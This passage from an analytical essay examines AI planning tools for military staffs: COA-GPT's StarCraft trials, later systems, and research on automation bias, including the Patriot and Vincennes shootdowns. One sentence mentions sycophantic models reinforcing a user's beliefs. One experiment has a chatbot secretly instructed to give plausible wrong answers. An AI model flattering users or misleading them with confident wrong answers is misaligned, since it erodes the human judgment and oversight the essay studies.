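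COA-GPT also used the staff's assumptions as planning information. If officers had told it that the harbour would be open, nothing in the procedure would have prompted them to ask whether that was true.

### The StarCraft test

Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with units adjusted to resemble tanks, infantry and aircraft. A friendly force of 16 units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The score rose by ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by ten for each friendly unit lost or driven back across a bridge.

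The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. They compared the scores with those of a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times, and of earlier AI systems, which had learned it by trial and error. Even without comments from a planner, the text-only version outscored the earlier systems on average, and it needed seconds, while one of those systems had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Comments from a planner raised COA-GPT's scores and made them more consistent. The best version scored 3.4 percent below the human expert.

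COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. The researchers suggest this was because each of its units followed a single order from start to finish, while the expert and the earlier systems could redirect units throughout the battle. The expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy units.

These results are impressive for a system with no training on the scenario, but they rest on little data. The game is almost deterministic, so ten runs of one plan mostly repeat each other, and each version's score depends on only five plans. The planner also gave the same two instructions every time. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to assign the scout alone to one bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. Much of the tactical thinking in the best plans therefore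 came from people. The model did well at turning a sentence of guidance into orders for 16 units almost immediately.

The benefit that advocates value most is a choice of several options, and the experiment provides the least evidence about it. COA-GPT could offer several options, but the prompt asked for a single course of action, so the researchers did not test whether it would give a commander three plans that really differed.

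### Do game scores carry over to war?

Gallitelli, who favours AI planning tools, objects to the way COA-GPT scored its plans. He compares its casualty measure with the body counts that the Pentagon used to track progress in Vietnam under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. American units exaggerated enemy losses to please their superiors, and the counts were a poor guide to whether the Viet Cong would keep fighting. Gallitelli cites a later study in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. *WARBENCH* (2026), which tests language models on military decisions, raises the same concern about systems that pursue only casualties or territory.

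The scoring rule can give the same score to two plans that few commanders would consider equal. Suppose both plans get the same number of units across the river, but one destroys ten enemy units and loses eight, while the other destroys four and loses two. Both earn 20 points from the fighting. Goecks and Waytowich also list no points for capturing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission.

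Even with a better score, the test would still be limited, because the prompt gave COA-GPT the exact position of every enemy unit. The officers in Leddo's experiment struggled to find out where the tank army was going, but COA-GPT would have had that information from the start. Its opponent was also easy to plan against, because enemy ground units moved to fixed positions, enemy aviation flew a set patrol, and neither adapted to the plan. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge this and name a more realistic opponent as future work.

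Gallitelli's remedy is a "COA-GPT 2.0" that treats uncertainty as part of the problem. It would play each plan under many different conditions and report a range of outcomes with a level of confidence. It would also update orders as the battle changed. With invented numbers, the landing shows what this could add:

| Plan | Chance of success if the harbour opens | Chance of success if it stays closed | Overall, if the harbour is 90 percent likely to open |
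|---|---|---|---|
| Main port only | 85% | 5% | 77% |
| Two ports | 82% | 60% | 80% |

If the harbour is open in every run of a simulation, the results would favour the main port. Closing it in a tenth of the runs would shift the results towards using two ports and show the staff how much depends on the host government. However, somebody has to include the possibility of closure in the simulation and estimate how likely it is. If nobody has noticed the assumption that the harbour will be open, it will stay open in every run.

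The objection is therefore strong against treating a high score as proof of a good plan, but weaker against using simulations to look for flaws. A simulation can show that tanks will run out of fuel before they reach a river even if its model of the enemy's morale is worthless. Human wargames also simplify, and staffs under pressure have often skipped them, so even a crude simulation may be better than what staffs would otherwise do.

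### Systems since COA-GPT

Armed forces have moved on from this prototype. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists several American projects. Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama model into Defense Llama, released in November 2024, to draft courses of action and analyse adversaries. Thunderforge, from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, followed in March 2025. US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific have piloted it for wargaming and for planning across whole theatres of war. The list gives the intended uses of these products but no evidence that they improve plans.

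Researchers have also worked on checking plans. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) criticises most earlier studies for neglecting the step-by-step procedures in doctrine, and proposes a system that follows them. In *IFPV* (2026), language-model agents draft plans that must respect limits on space, resources and coordination between units. A simulated adversary then tests each plan, and the agents use the results in further drafting. This closes a gap in COA-GPT, which gave scores only after the planner had approved the plan. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) takes its methods from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on an opponent's choices, and cites the programs that mastered poker and the board game Diplomacy.

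An opponent that responds is a much harder test than a fixed patrol. But somebody still designed that opponent, and in poker both sides at least know the rules.

### AI as enemy and critic

Advocates also want software to criticise plans. Farnell and Coffey argue that planners under stress fall back on their own familiar way of fighting and forget that the enemy also makes choices. They argue that an AI agent could keep reminding planners of the enemy's point of view. Liikola and Blomvall want software to generate enemy courses of action continuously, from the probable to the improbable.

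Liikola and Blomvall's main example is Crimea. In February 2014, Russian special forces without insignia seized the Crimean parliament. The operation didn't look like a typical war or protest, and more than two weeks later Western media were still calling the soldiers "separatists". Liikola and Blomvall suggest that AI agents might have raised the possibility of such an operation beforehand. They admit that broad planning might not have prevented the seizure, but they think it could have helped people recognise it sooner. This argument is speculative, and if a tool listed a hundred improbable attacks, staff would still have to decide which ones deserved attention.

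Jensen and Strohmeyer propose using competing teams of AI agents. A commander might ask one team to plan a defence of the ground his force holds, and another to plan an early attack that disrupts the enemy's preparations. Each team could then look for weaknesses in the other's plan. The commander would have two serious options from the beginning, instead of a favourite and a token alternative. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that this depends on the commander having enough experience to ask the right questions.

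In the landing example, an officer could give a model the draft plan and ask it, in three separate requests, to list everything that must be true for the plan to work, to describe how the enemy commander might defeat it, and to assume the plan had failed and explain why. Bryant recommends the last exercise for human planners. Software could make it quick enough to do every time, and an officer may find it safer to pass on a printed list of objections than to contradict a general in person.

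There is little evidence so far that the objections would be the right ones. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested language models in wargames and concluded that their strategic reasoning was at an early stage, but its example was a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and models have improved considerably since. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a more telling case. In July 2025, student strategists at the US Army War College had to propose a policy after a Chinese cyberattack. They left out Taiwan throughout the exercise, and Donovan, the Scale AI tool they were using, did not mention it either. The human lead facilitator noticed the omission.

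Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot make the kind of inference that an unfamiliar situation requires. One exercise cannot support such a general claim, and they call their own evidence anecdotal. They also do not say whether anyone asked Donovan what the students had left out, as they would if it were serving as a critic. But the case counts against the hope that a tool will raise a missing consideration unprompted. Here that consideration was Taiwan, which neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned.

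### Can a tool escape the tradition it was built on?

Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), two instructors at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College, raise a further objection in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which is that armed forces have different planning traditions. American and British planners typically analyse the enemy part by part to find its centre of gravity, the source of strength on which everything else depends. The German tradition relies more on a commander's judgment of where to concentrate as the battle develops. Soviet planners aimed for sustained pressure on the whole enemy system, with attention to logistics and the sequence of operations.

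Sookermany and Slensvik argue that AI tools suit the first of these approaches best, because software handles networks and data more easily than it handles a commander's sense of timing. A tool may therefore reinforce one way of seeing a war and lead planners to neglect the others. If the adversary thinks differently, the staff may attack a target that looks decisive in its own analysis but matters little to the enemy.

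They have seen something similar without AI. In their exercises, student teams that followed the standard procedure often settled quickly on similar analyses and courses of action. Teams that spent longer asking what kept the adversary fighting, or how its leaders understood risk, reached markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve. These are teachers' observations, without numbers, but they fit the older reports of options that closely resembled each other.

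COA-GPT shows how a designer's choices can limit a plan before anyone reads it. Its standing instructions required every friendly unit to receive one of two commands, either to move towards a point and attack anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. There was no command to wait, withdraw or form a reserve. Gallitelli counts the doctrine in the prompt as an advantage because it keeps the quality of plans steady when officers are tired or inexperienced. But it does so by making the plans more alike, which weakens the argument that AI helps by producing many of them. If the instructions name the main port as the landing site, the thirtieth draft is no more likely than the first to use two ports.

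The best reply is that software can change its framework more easily than a staff can. Jensen and Strohmeyer suggest giving each team of agents its own library of history and theory, and adjusting how much its output varies. Liikola and Blomvall imagine a planning group of six in which AI fills two or three places, each with a different perspective. Officers who all attended the same college would struggle to produce that variety themselves. But they still have to decide which perspectives to include, and several agents running on one model may share the same blind spots. Liikola and Blomvall accept that AI also simplifies, because its designers build it to compute efficiently and pursue set goals. They warn that a staff that uses AI mainly to reduce information may end up with the same rigid plans as before.

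## The case that AI tools make planners' errors worse

Critics of AI planning tools often agree with advocates that staffs are tired, hurried and inclined to simplify, but they expect such staffs to use the software carelessly too. An officer who has no time to read forty reports also has little time to check a summary of them, and a staff that used to settle for its first workable plan can settle for the first plan the software lists.

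In the invented landing, the errors could build on each other. Forty intelligence reports arrive overnight, and a language model condenses them into one page. The intelligence officer finds answers to her main questions there, so she doesn't open the reports and spends the hour saved on an air-defence briefing. A second tool ranks five plans, all of which use the main port, and the staff debates their order. The summary includes the sentence "The host government will open the harbour", although the diplomat who wrote the original report thought this only likely. Both tools have worked well for weeks, so nobody checks the report. Two years later, few officers on that staff have built a picture of the enemy from raw reports, so they are poorly placed to notice the software's mistakes.

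Each step makes the next one easier, but the process can stop at any point. For example, if one officer opens the diplomat's report, the staff learns that its plan is based on a guess.

Recent critics emphasise different parts of this chain. The lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), warn that speed and scale can leave people too little room for judgment. Sookermany and Slensvik worry that software will reinforce a single way of analysing an enemy. In Wilcox and Metcalf's War College exercise, students left out Taiwan, and using an AI tool did not expose the omission. None of these critics measured the whole chain in a working staff. The evidence for its separate parts comes mostly from aviation, industry, medicine and experiments with chatbots.

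### Advice in place of a search

People who receive a recommendation tend to look for less information themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid that monitored the system and recommended actions. Both groups had the same instruments, which were always right. The aid was very reliable, but it gave no warning of a few events, and for a few others it recommended an action that the instruments contradicted.

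Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 percent of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97 percent of the same events for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

Both groups could see the same gauges, so the aid must have changed how students used them. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' explanation. They thought automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to work through all the information they have.

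*Automation*, which compared performance on the same events with and without an aid, also found that people with the aid did modestly better on events where it made no error. An experiment with scheduled failures can show how people react to them, but not whether people with the aid would do better over a year of ordinary flights.

Critics can argue that planners have more reason to skip the check than the students did, because reading forty reports takes hours, while a student could test the aid's advice by glancing at a gauge. But planners usually have more time than a simulated flight allows, and their colleagues may have read one of the reports.

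Colleagues may help less than expected. In a later study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation had not flagged (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directives (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, possibly because a missing warning gives a trained user no recommendation to doubt. Unlike the crews, specialists on a military staff read different material, so one of them may know what a summary left out, but they lose this protection if they all read the same summary.

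### Attention moves to other work

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed such errors to how people divide their attention in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency here means checking an automated system too little because it seems to be working. People with several tasks shift attention from the automated one to the others. In the experiments they reviewed, complacency appeared mainly when people had several tasks, and it affected experts as well as novices. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The crew study supports this for omission errors but not for commission errors.

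It is often sensible for an officer to spend less time checking an AI summary and more on other work, such as writing an air-defence briefing. If she rechecks every line, she gains nothing from having the summary. She goes wrong only if she checks it less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. To judge how much checking is enough, she needs to know how often the summaries leave out something important, and few staffs are likely to have measured that.

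Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that people showed the bias even when they had only one task. Their review compared health care with human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis, and checking the advice was complicated. Lyell and Coiera associated the bias with cognitive load, the mental effort that a decision demands. A commander therefore might not prevent the bias by giving one officer nothing to do except check the AI tool's advice.

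Situation assessment resembles medical diagnosis. An intelligence officer infers the enemy's intention from trenches, fuel trucks and radio traffic, much as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms. Both have to combine several uncertain signs to check a conclusion. These results are therefore more relevant to planning than experiments in which people only watch gauges.

### What a ranked list leaves out

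A ranked list can change the question that a staff tries to answer. Officers planning a landing from scratch have to ask how the force could get ashore, but if they start with five ranked plans, they are likely to ask which is best. If all five use the main port, nothing on the list shows that the force could land elsewhere.

Experiments on anchoring make this effect plausible. In one, an irrelevant number from a spun wheel pulled people's estimates towards it, and a plan at the top of an official-looking list can probably pull a discussion towards it in the same way. But the participants estimated a single number within moments, so the experiment doesn't measure how far a list narrows a staff's search over two days, especially if the commander has told the staff to look for alternatives.

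Officers can review an AI tool's ranked list, but they may be unable to check the ranking. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, faster and by more exact criteria, and then ask a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because the operator cannot repeat the calculation in the time available and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

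If software ranks 73 plans by simulating each a thousand times, no officer can redo the 73,000 runs. He can judge whether the top plan seems reasonable. But a landing at the main port will seem reasonable to an officer who already expected to land there, so his review adds little when he and the software share an assumption.

The problem is less severe when an officer can test the result without repeating the calculation, for example by telephoning the host government about the harbour or asking an engineer whether the bridge will carry tanks. Bainbridge also suggested, as a partial remedy, that the computer work by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

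### Fluent text and false confidence

A language model's wording can convey more certainty than the evidence supports. In the landing example, "likely" in the diplomat's report became "will" in the summary. A human writer can make the same change, but a colleague can ask him how sure he is. A sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with its user, can also reinforce what the officer already believes.

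*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 paper, describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without fluent advice from a conversational AI. With the AI, their confidence rose and the work felt easier, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification.

Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School measured how often people adopt a chatbot's wrong answers in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They ran three experiments, partly in a laboratory and partly online. The 1,372 participants answered seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

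Participants with access to the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could ignore it or consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave chose at random which puzzles got the wrong answer.

In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time. People without a chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with one solved 71 percent when its answer was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong.

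Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65.3 percent among those who worked alone. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, yet people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

The 79.8 percent figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds. It gave the wrong answers people are already inclined to give, so some who "followed" it would have made the same mistakes anyway. The fall in accuracy of about 14 points, from 45.8 to 31.5 percent, is a better measure of the harm. That fall is averaged over all puzzles, including those for which participants never opened the chat. If the chatbot had no effect on those, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where participants consulted it.

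In the second experiment, half of the participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the others had no limit.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice after consulting the chatbot | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after consulting the chatbot | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved a puzzle with no chatbot available | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Solved a puzzle with a chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

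The time limit made people less accurate with or without a chatbot, but it did not reliably change how often they followed wrong advice. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, however, time pressure favoured what they call cognitive surrender, or adopting the AI's answer without scrutiny. Most of that change came from people who consulted the chatbot, rejected its wrong answer and then had to find the right one. Their share of successful corrections fell by about 12 points, to 6.2 percent, while the share who rejected the wrong answer but gave another wrong one rose by about 8 points. This suggests that hurried staff officers could notice a bad recommendation and still lack the time to work out a better one.

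In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Those participants rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. They still accepted it more than half the time, and military planners cannot expect such immediate feedback on their plans.

### When a better tool lets more errors through

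People have less reason to check a tool with a good record. Lyell and Coiera found that users made more automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy was consistent than with aids whose accuracy varied. Occasional bad spells probably remind users to keep checking. The finding is about how consistent the accuracy is, not how high, but a tool that rarely fails will often seem consistent to its users.

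Bainbridge wrote that operators in industrial plants do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Research on vigilance had shown that even motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them write readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Planners required to sign every AI recommendation could similarly sign without considering what it says.

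A more accurate tool can let more errors through if people check its output less carefully. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, so 10 get through. A better tool makes only 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, but reviewers trust it and catch only 30 percent of them, so 14 get through.

| | Older tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
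| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong recommendations that pass | 10 | 14 |

The number that pass is the number of recommendations, multiplied by the tool's error rate and by the share of errors that reviewers miss. If *e* is the error rate and *c* is the share that reviewers catch, the better tool gives a worse result when

*e*₂ × (1 − *c*₂) > *e*₁ × (1 − *c*₁),

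where 1 stands for the older tool and 2 for the better one. In words, the reviewers' miss rate has to grow by a larger factor than the tool's error rate shrinks. Here the error rate falls by a factor of 2.5, from 5 to 2 percent, while the miss rate grows by a factor of 3.5, from 20 to 70 percent. The two tools would do equally well if reviewers of the better one caught half of its errors.

The harm that trust can do is also limited. With the older tool, 1 percent of all recommendations are wrong and pass review. If a new tool is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, fewer errors get through even if nobody checks it. The critics' argument therefore applies to tools that are accurate enough for planners to trust but still wrong often enough to need checking.

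The catch rate can fall even when reviewers are as careful as before, because the errors that remain may be harder to spot. Of the older tool's 50 errors, perhaps 40 were obvious and 10 were subtle, and reviewers caught all of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. If the developers then remove 30 obvious errors, 10 obvious and 10 subtle ones remain. Equally careful reviewers would catch 10 of these 20, so their catch rate would fall from 80 to 50 percent, although they would miss the same 10 errors as before. In the example, reviewers catch only 6, so trust accounts for the 4 obvious errors that they now miss. A command whose catch rate falls should find out which kinds of error its officers are missing before it blames them.

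The count also gives every error equal weight, although one missed minefield does more harm than fourteen slightly inefficient fuel schedules. It leaves out the hours reviewers spend checking and the good recommendations they wrongly reject. Commands cannot easily fill in such a table for campaign plans, because nobody can say with certainty how many of those plans were wrong.

### Skills that go unused

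Noticing when the software is wrong takes the skills that the software replaces. Bainbridge pointed out that people lose skills they do not use. An operator who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again by the time he has to take over. He also takes over when something has gone wrong, which calls for unusual skill.

Bainbridge distinguished this long-term loss from a short-term one. Operators who control a plant by hand build up a picture of what it is doing and will do next. Some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel for it. An operator who has only monitored the machine lacks that picture and has to act on minimal information in an emergency. Similarly, an officer who has spent a day comparing reports knows which claims are poorly supported and which sources disagree. If the summarising tool fails during the landing, an officer who has read only its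 output has to start on the reports from the beginning.

The first users of a new tool may hide the problem, because they learned to plan without it and can spot many of its mistakes. Bainbridge saw this in plants where former manual operators monitored the new automation, and she feared that later generations would lack the skills those systems depended on. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

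Some recent evidence comes from medicine, where Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI in colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

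Officers plan campaigns far less often than doctors perform colonoscopies, so most campaign planners have less practised skill to lose. The greater risk may be that exercises, where they do most of their learning, become practice in editing a machine's drafts. An officer who has never had to work out the enemy's likely plan from a pile of messages cannot learn to do so by approving a summary. But if software takes over formatting and map drawing, officers could have more time to practise this skill in the same exercise.

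### From gauges and puzzles to plans

The critics' case is weakest where it applies these experiments to planning. In most of the experiments, people watched instruments or answered questions with known answers. They worked alone or in pairs, usually for a short time, and researchers had planted the wrong advice. A planning staff works for days on a problem without a known solution, and its members can argue with each other. They may return to a bad assumption and correct it, which an individual in a laboratory would have had no second chance to do.

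The experiments also used people who would have done fairly well without an aid. In the flight simulator, unaided students caught 97 percent of the critical events, so the aid had much more room to hurt their performance than to improve it. By contrast, few of the hurried officers in the study by Leddo and colleagues found the enemy tank army. A tool that mentioned the army in half of its summaries could make officers stop searching and still leave a hurried staff better informed. Similarly, if nobody would have read the forty reports anyway, the summary did not cause the staff to miss the mines.

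Critics can reply that advice about plans is harder to check than advice about gauges, which should make people more dependent on it. The diagnosis tasks in Lyell and Coiera's review partly support this, but Lyell and Coiera warn that studies report the bias in very different ways and that few tested its statistical significance against a control group. *Black Box Warning* cites an example from medical practice in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10 percent.

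Critics cannot assume that automation bias is worse in more complex tasks. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed medicines with the help of software alerts. As critics would expect, participants missed errors that the software did not flag and acted on alerts that were wrong. But neither more complex tasks nor interruptions increased these errors, and correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

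The critics' evidence also applies more directly to some parts of a staff's work than to others. Officers who check target labels or watch for alerts do much the same work as the students in the simulator, so it applies to them fairly directly. It applies less directly to an officer reading a summary, although she too can miss what the software has left out. The claim that ranked lists narrow a staff's search for courses of action depends mostly on anchoring experiments, in which nobody had to write a plan.

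## The case that training, design and command practice decide the outcome

Some researchers think the effect of an AI planning tool depends on who uses it, how it presents its advice and what the organisation rewards. They expect the same software to improve judgment in one headquarters and weaken it in another. Advocates and critics of these tools, by contrast, often write as if the tool alone determined the outcome.

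Suppose two staffs plan the invented landing with the same summarising software. The first commander has it set to keep the word "likely" and link each claim to its source, and asks every morning which claims nobody has traced. The second accepts a summary without sources and praises whoever briefs fastest. The first staff will probably telephone the host government about the harbour, and the second probably won't.

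The CSET report *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) argues that organisations can reduce automation bias by paying attention to users, design and their own procedures. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, shares this view but is more pessimistic. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he draws on more than 35 years of work with one air-defence system and considers the human side of automation harder to fix than the technology. Yee-Kuang Heng, who studies decisions to go to war, recommends education, people who challenge assumptions, and institutional checks such as audit trails. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) calls for clear procedures and for independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure.

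The view that training, design and command practice decide the outcome is easy to accept but hard to refute, because its supporters can blame the training after a failure and credit it after a success. To test it, someone has to name a practice in advance and measure whether it reduces errors.

### Users, design and organisation

Kahn and colleagues use Tesla's driver-assistance software to show how users misjudge a tool. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and added more prominent warnings through a software update. The update required no training, and drivers could ignore the notes that came with it. Four months later the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked.

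Better-trained users can still struggle with a poor design. Airbus builds limits into its aircraft that pilots cannot override, while Boeing warns pilots but lets them exceed the limits. Kahn and colleagues consider both approaches safe when a manufacturer applies them consistently and explains them. Boeing departed from its usual approach when it added software to the 737 Max that could push the nose down, and it did not explain the change well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

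Replacing a planning tool's language model overnight creates a similar problem. Officers may have learned over several months that the old model exaggerated enemy strength. If the new one underestimates it, their habit of correcting downwards will make the error larger.

These cases show how accidents can happen, but not how often each cause matters. Kahn and colleagues chose them because something went wrong, and most had several causes.

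### When a commander should rely on a system

CSET's *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) also offers commanders a way to judge a system before they use it, organised around scope, data and the interaction between people and machines.

A system's scope is what it should and should not do. A tool that maps what a sniper could see from a hilltop has a narrow scope, so engineers can test it thoroughly. Vendors have demonstrated broader tools, such as chatbots that identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to vehicles. Probasco and colleagues worry that operators will use such a chatbot for untested tasks. Even a well-tested tool can fail in a new setting. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in images of Houston might do badly in Germany, where the landscape looks different.

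A commander should ask whether the data behind the system supports its conclusions. CSET warns that the available sensors and enemy deception can skew that data. Software that counted troops in aerial photographs of Korea would have missed the hidden Chinese army, as the aircrews did, and might have given a precise but wrong count. Probasco and colleagues add that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

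The last part of the framework concerns how users interpret the output. Probasco and colleagues recall King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire. The advice was accurate, but he had misunderstood it. A planner could similarly misread "80 percent chance of success" if the figure assumes an open harbour.

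CSET recommends five measures to commanders:

- Decide in advance when and where the staff may use the system, and at what level of risk.
- Train operators, and examine those involved in lethal operations before they qualify.
- Certify units regularly, using data on how the system performs.
- Appoint an officer in each unit who is responsible for AI risks.
- Record system flaws and user mistakes, as the armed forces already do with accidents.

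The framework's questions are sensible precautions for a commander, but CSET reports no measurements of how much answering them improves decisions.

### How the Army came to trust Patriot

The best-known military comparison is between two air-defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Both have a mode in which a person must approve each shot, and another in which the system fires unless a person stops it.

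According to Hawley, when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated in lower, busier airspace, where objects were easier to misidentify.

During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to work through each engagement by hand. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system. It then reduced crews' training and experience, although Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper about the dangers of relying on automation. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

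During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. Afterwards, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot, so they ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

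The F-18 was lost under this new procedure. Radar interference created a false missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the first available launcher fired automatically. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and hit the aircraft. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know or had forgotten what his order would do.

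An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. The board also criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and a "missile" label would be right only 69 percent of the time. In an attack by 900 missiles, with the same number of friendly flights, the label would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Operators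 therefore have much less reason to trust the label when missiles are few, even if the system's error rate is the same.

Automation bias was only one cause. The Defense Science Board also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly and that batteries were poorly connected to other units. A careful crew with bad information and no one to ask could still have made a mistake.

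### What the Navy did differently

| | Patriot, US Army | AEGIS, US Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement by default | Several sailors help identify each track, even in an automatic mode |
| Attitude in training | Trust the system and react quickly | Expect some equipment to malfunction |
| Best-known failure | Two friendly aircraft in 2003 | An Iranian airliner in 1988 |

Kahn and colleagues conclude from this contrast that organisations can use very similar technology in different ways and build in different biases. Their account of how the two services work supports that conclusion, but it does not show that the Navy's approach is safer, because they give no error rates and the services operate in different places with different crews.

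Much of their evidence for the Navy's attitude comes from a 1991 training manual, written after the airliner was shot down. The manual warns that identification equipment may fail, but it also tells sailors that if time is short and they get no correct response, they must assume the contact is an enemy.

### What happened aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the AEGIS cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of bias against automation. They write that AEGIS correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but that the crew reported a descending military one.

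The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports only part of this account. The ship's data tapes show that AEGIS tracked the airliner accurately and recorded a steady climb, but it had not identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised AEGIS as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. Identifying the aircraft was up to the crew. AEGIS did receive an identification code of a kind airliners use, but military aircraft can send such codes too.

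The crew believed they faced an F-14 fighter partly because of an instrument reading. An operator briefly saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. His instrument picked up signals from a set distance and did not follow the aircraft he had selected. He left it pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew accepted this misleading reading and then overlooked accurate data from another device.

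The error about altitude came from a petty officer, who repeatedly reported in the last minute that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking the console in front of him. Captain Will Rogers was watching the gunboats on his display and depended on spoken reports about the air threat. The large screens could not show altitude as it changed. Rogers had also rearranged his air-defence team for the Gulf, and a less experienced officer had taken over one post. A reviewing general concluded that this had removed a double check.

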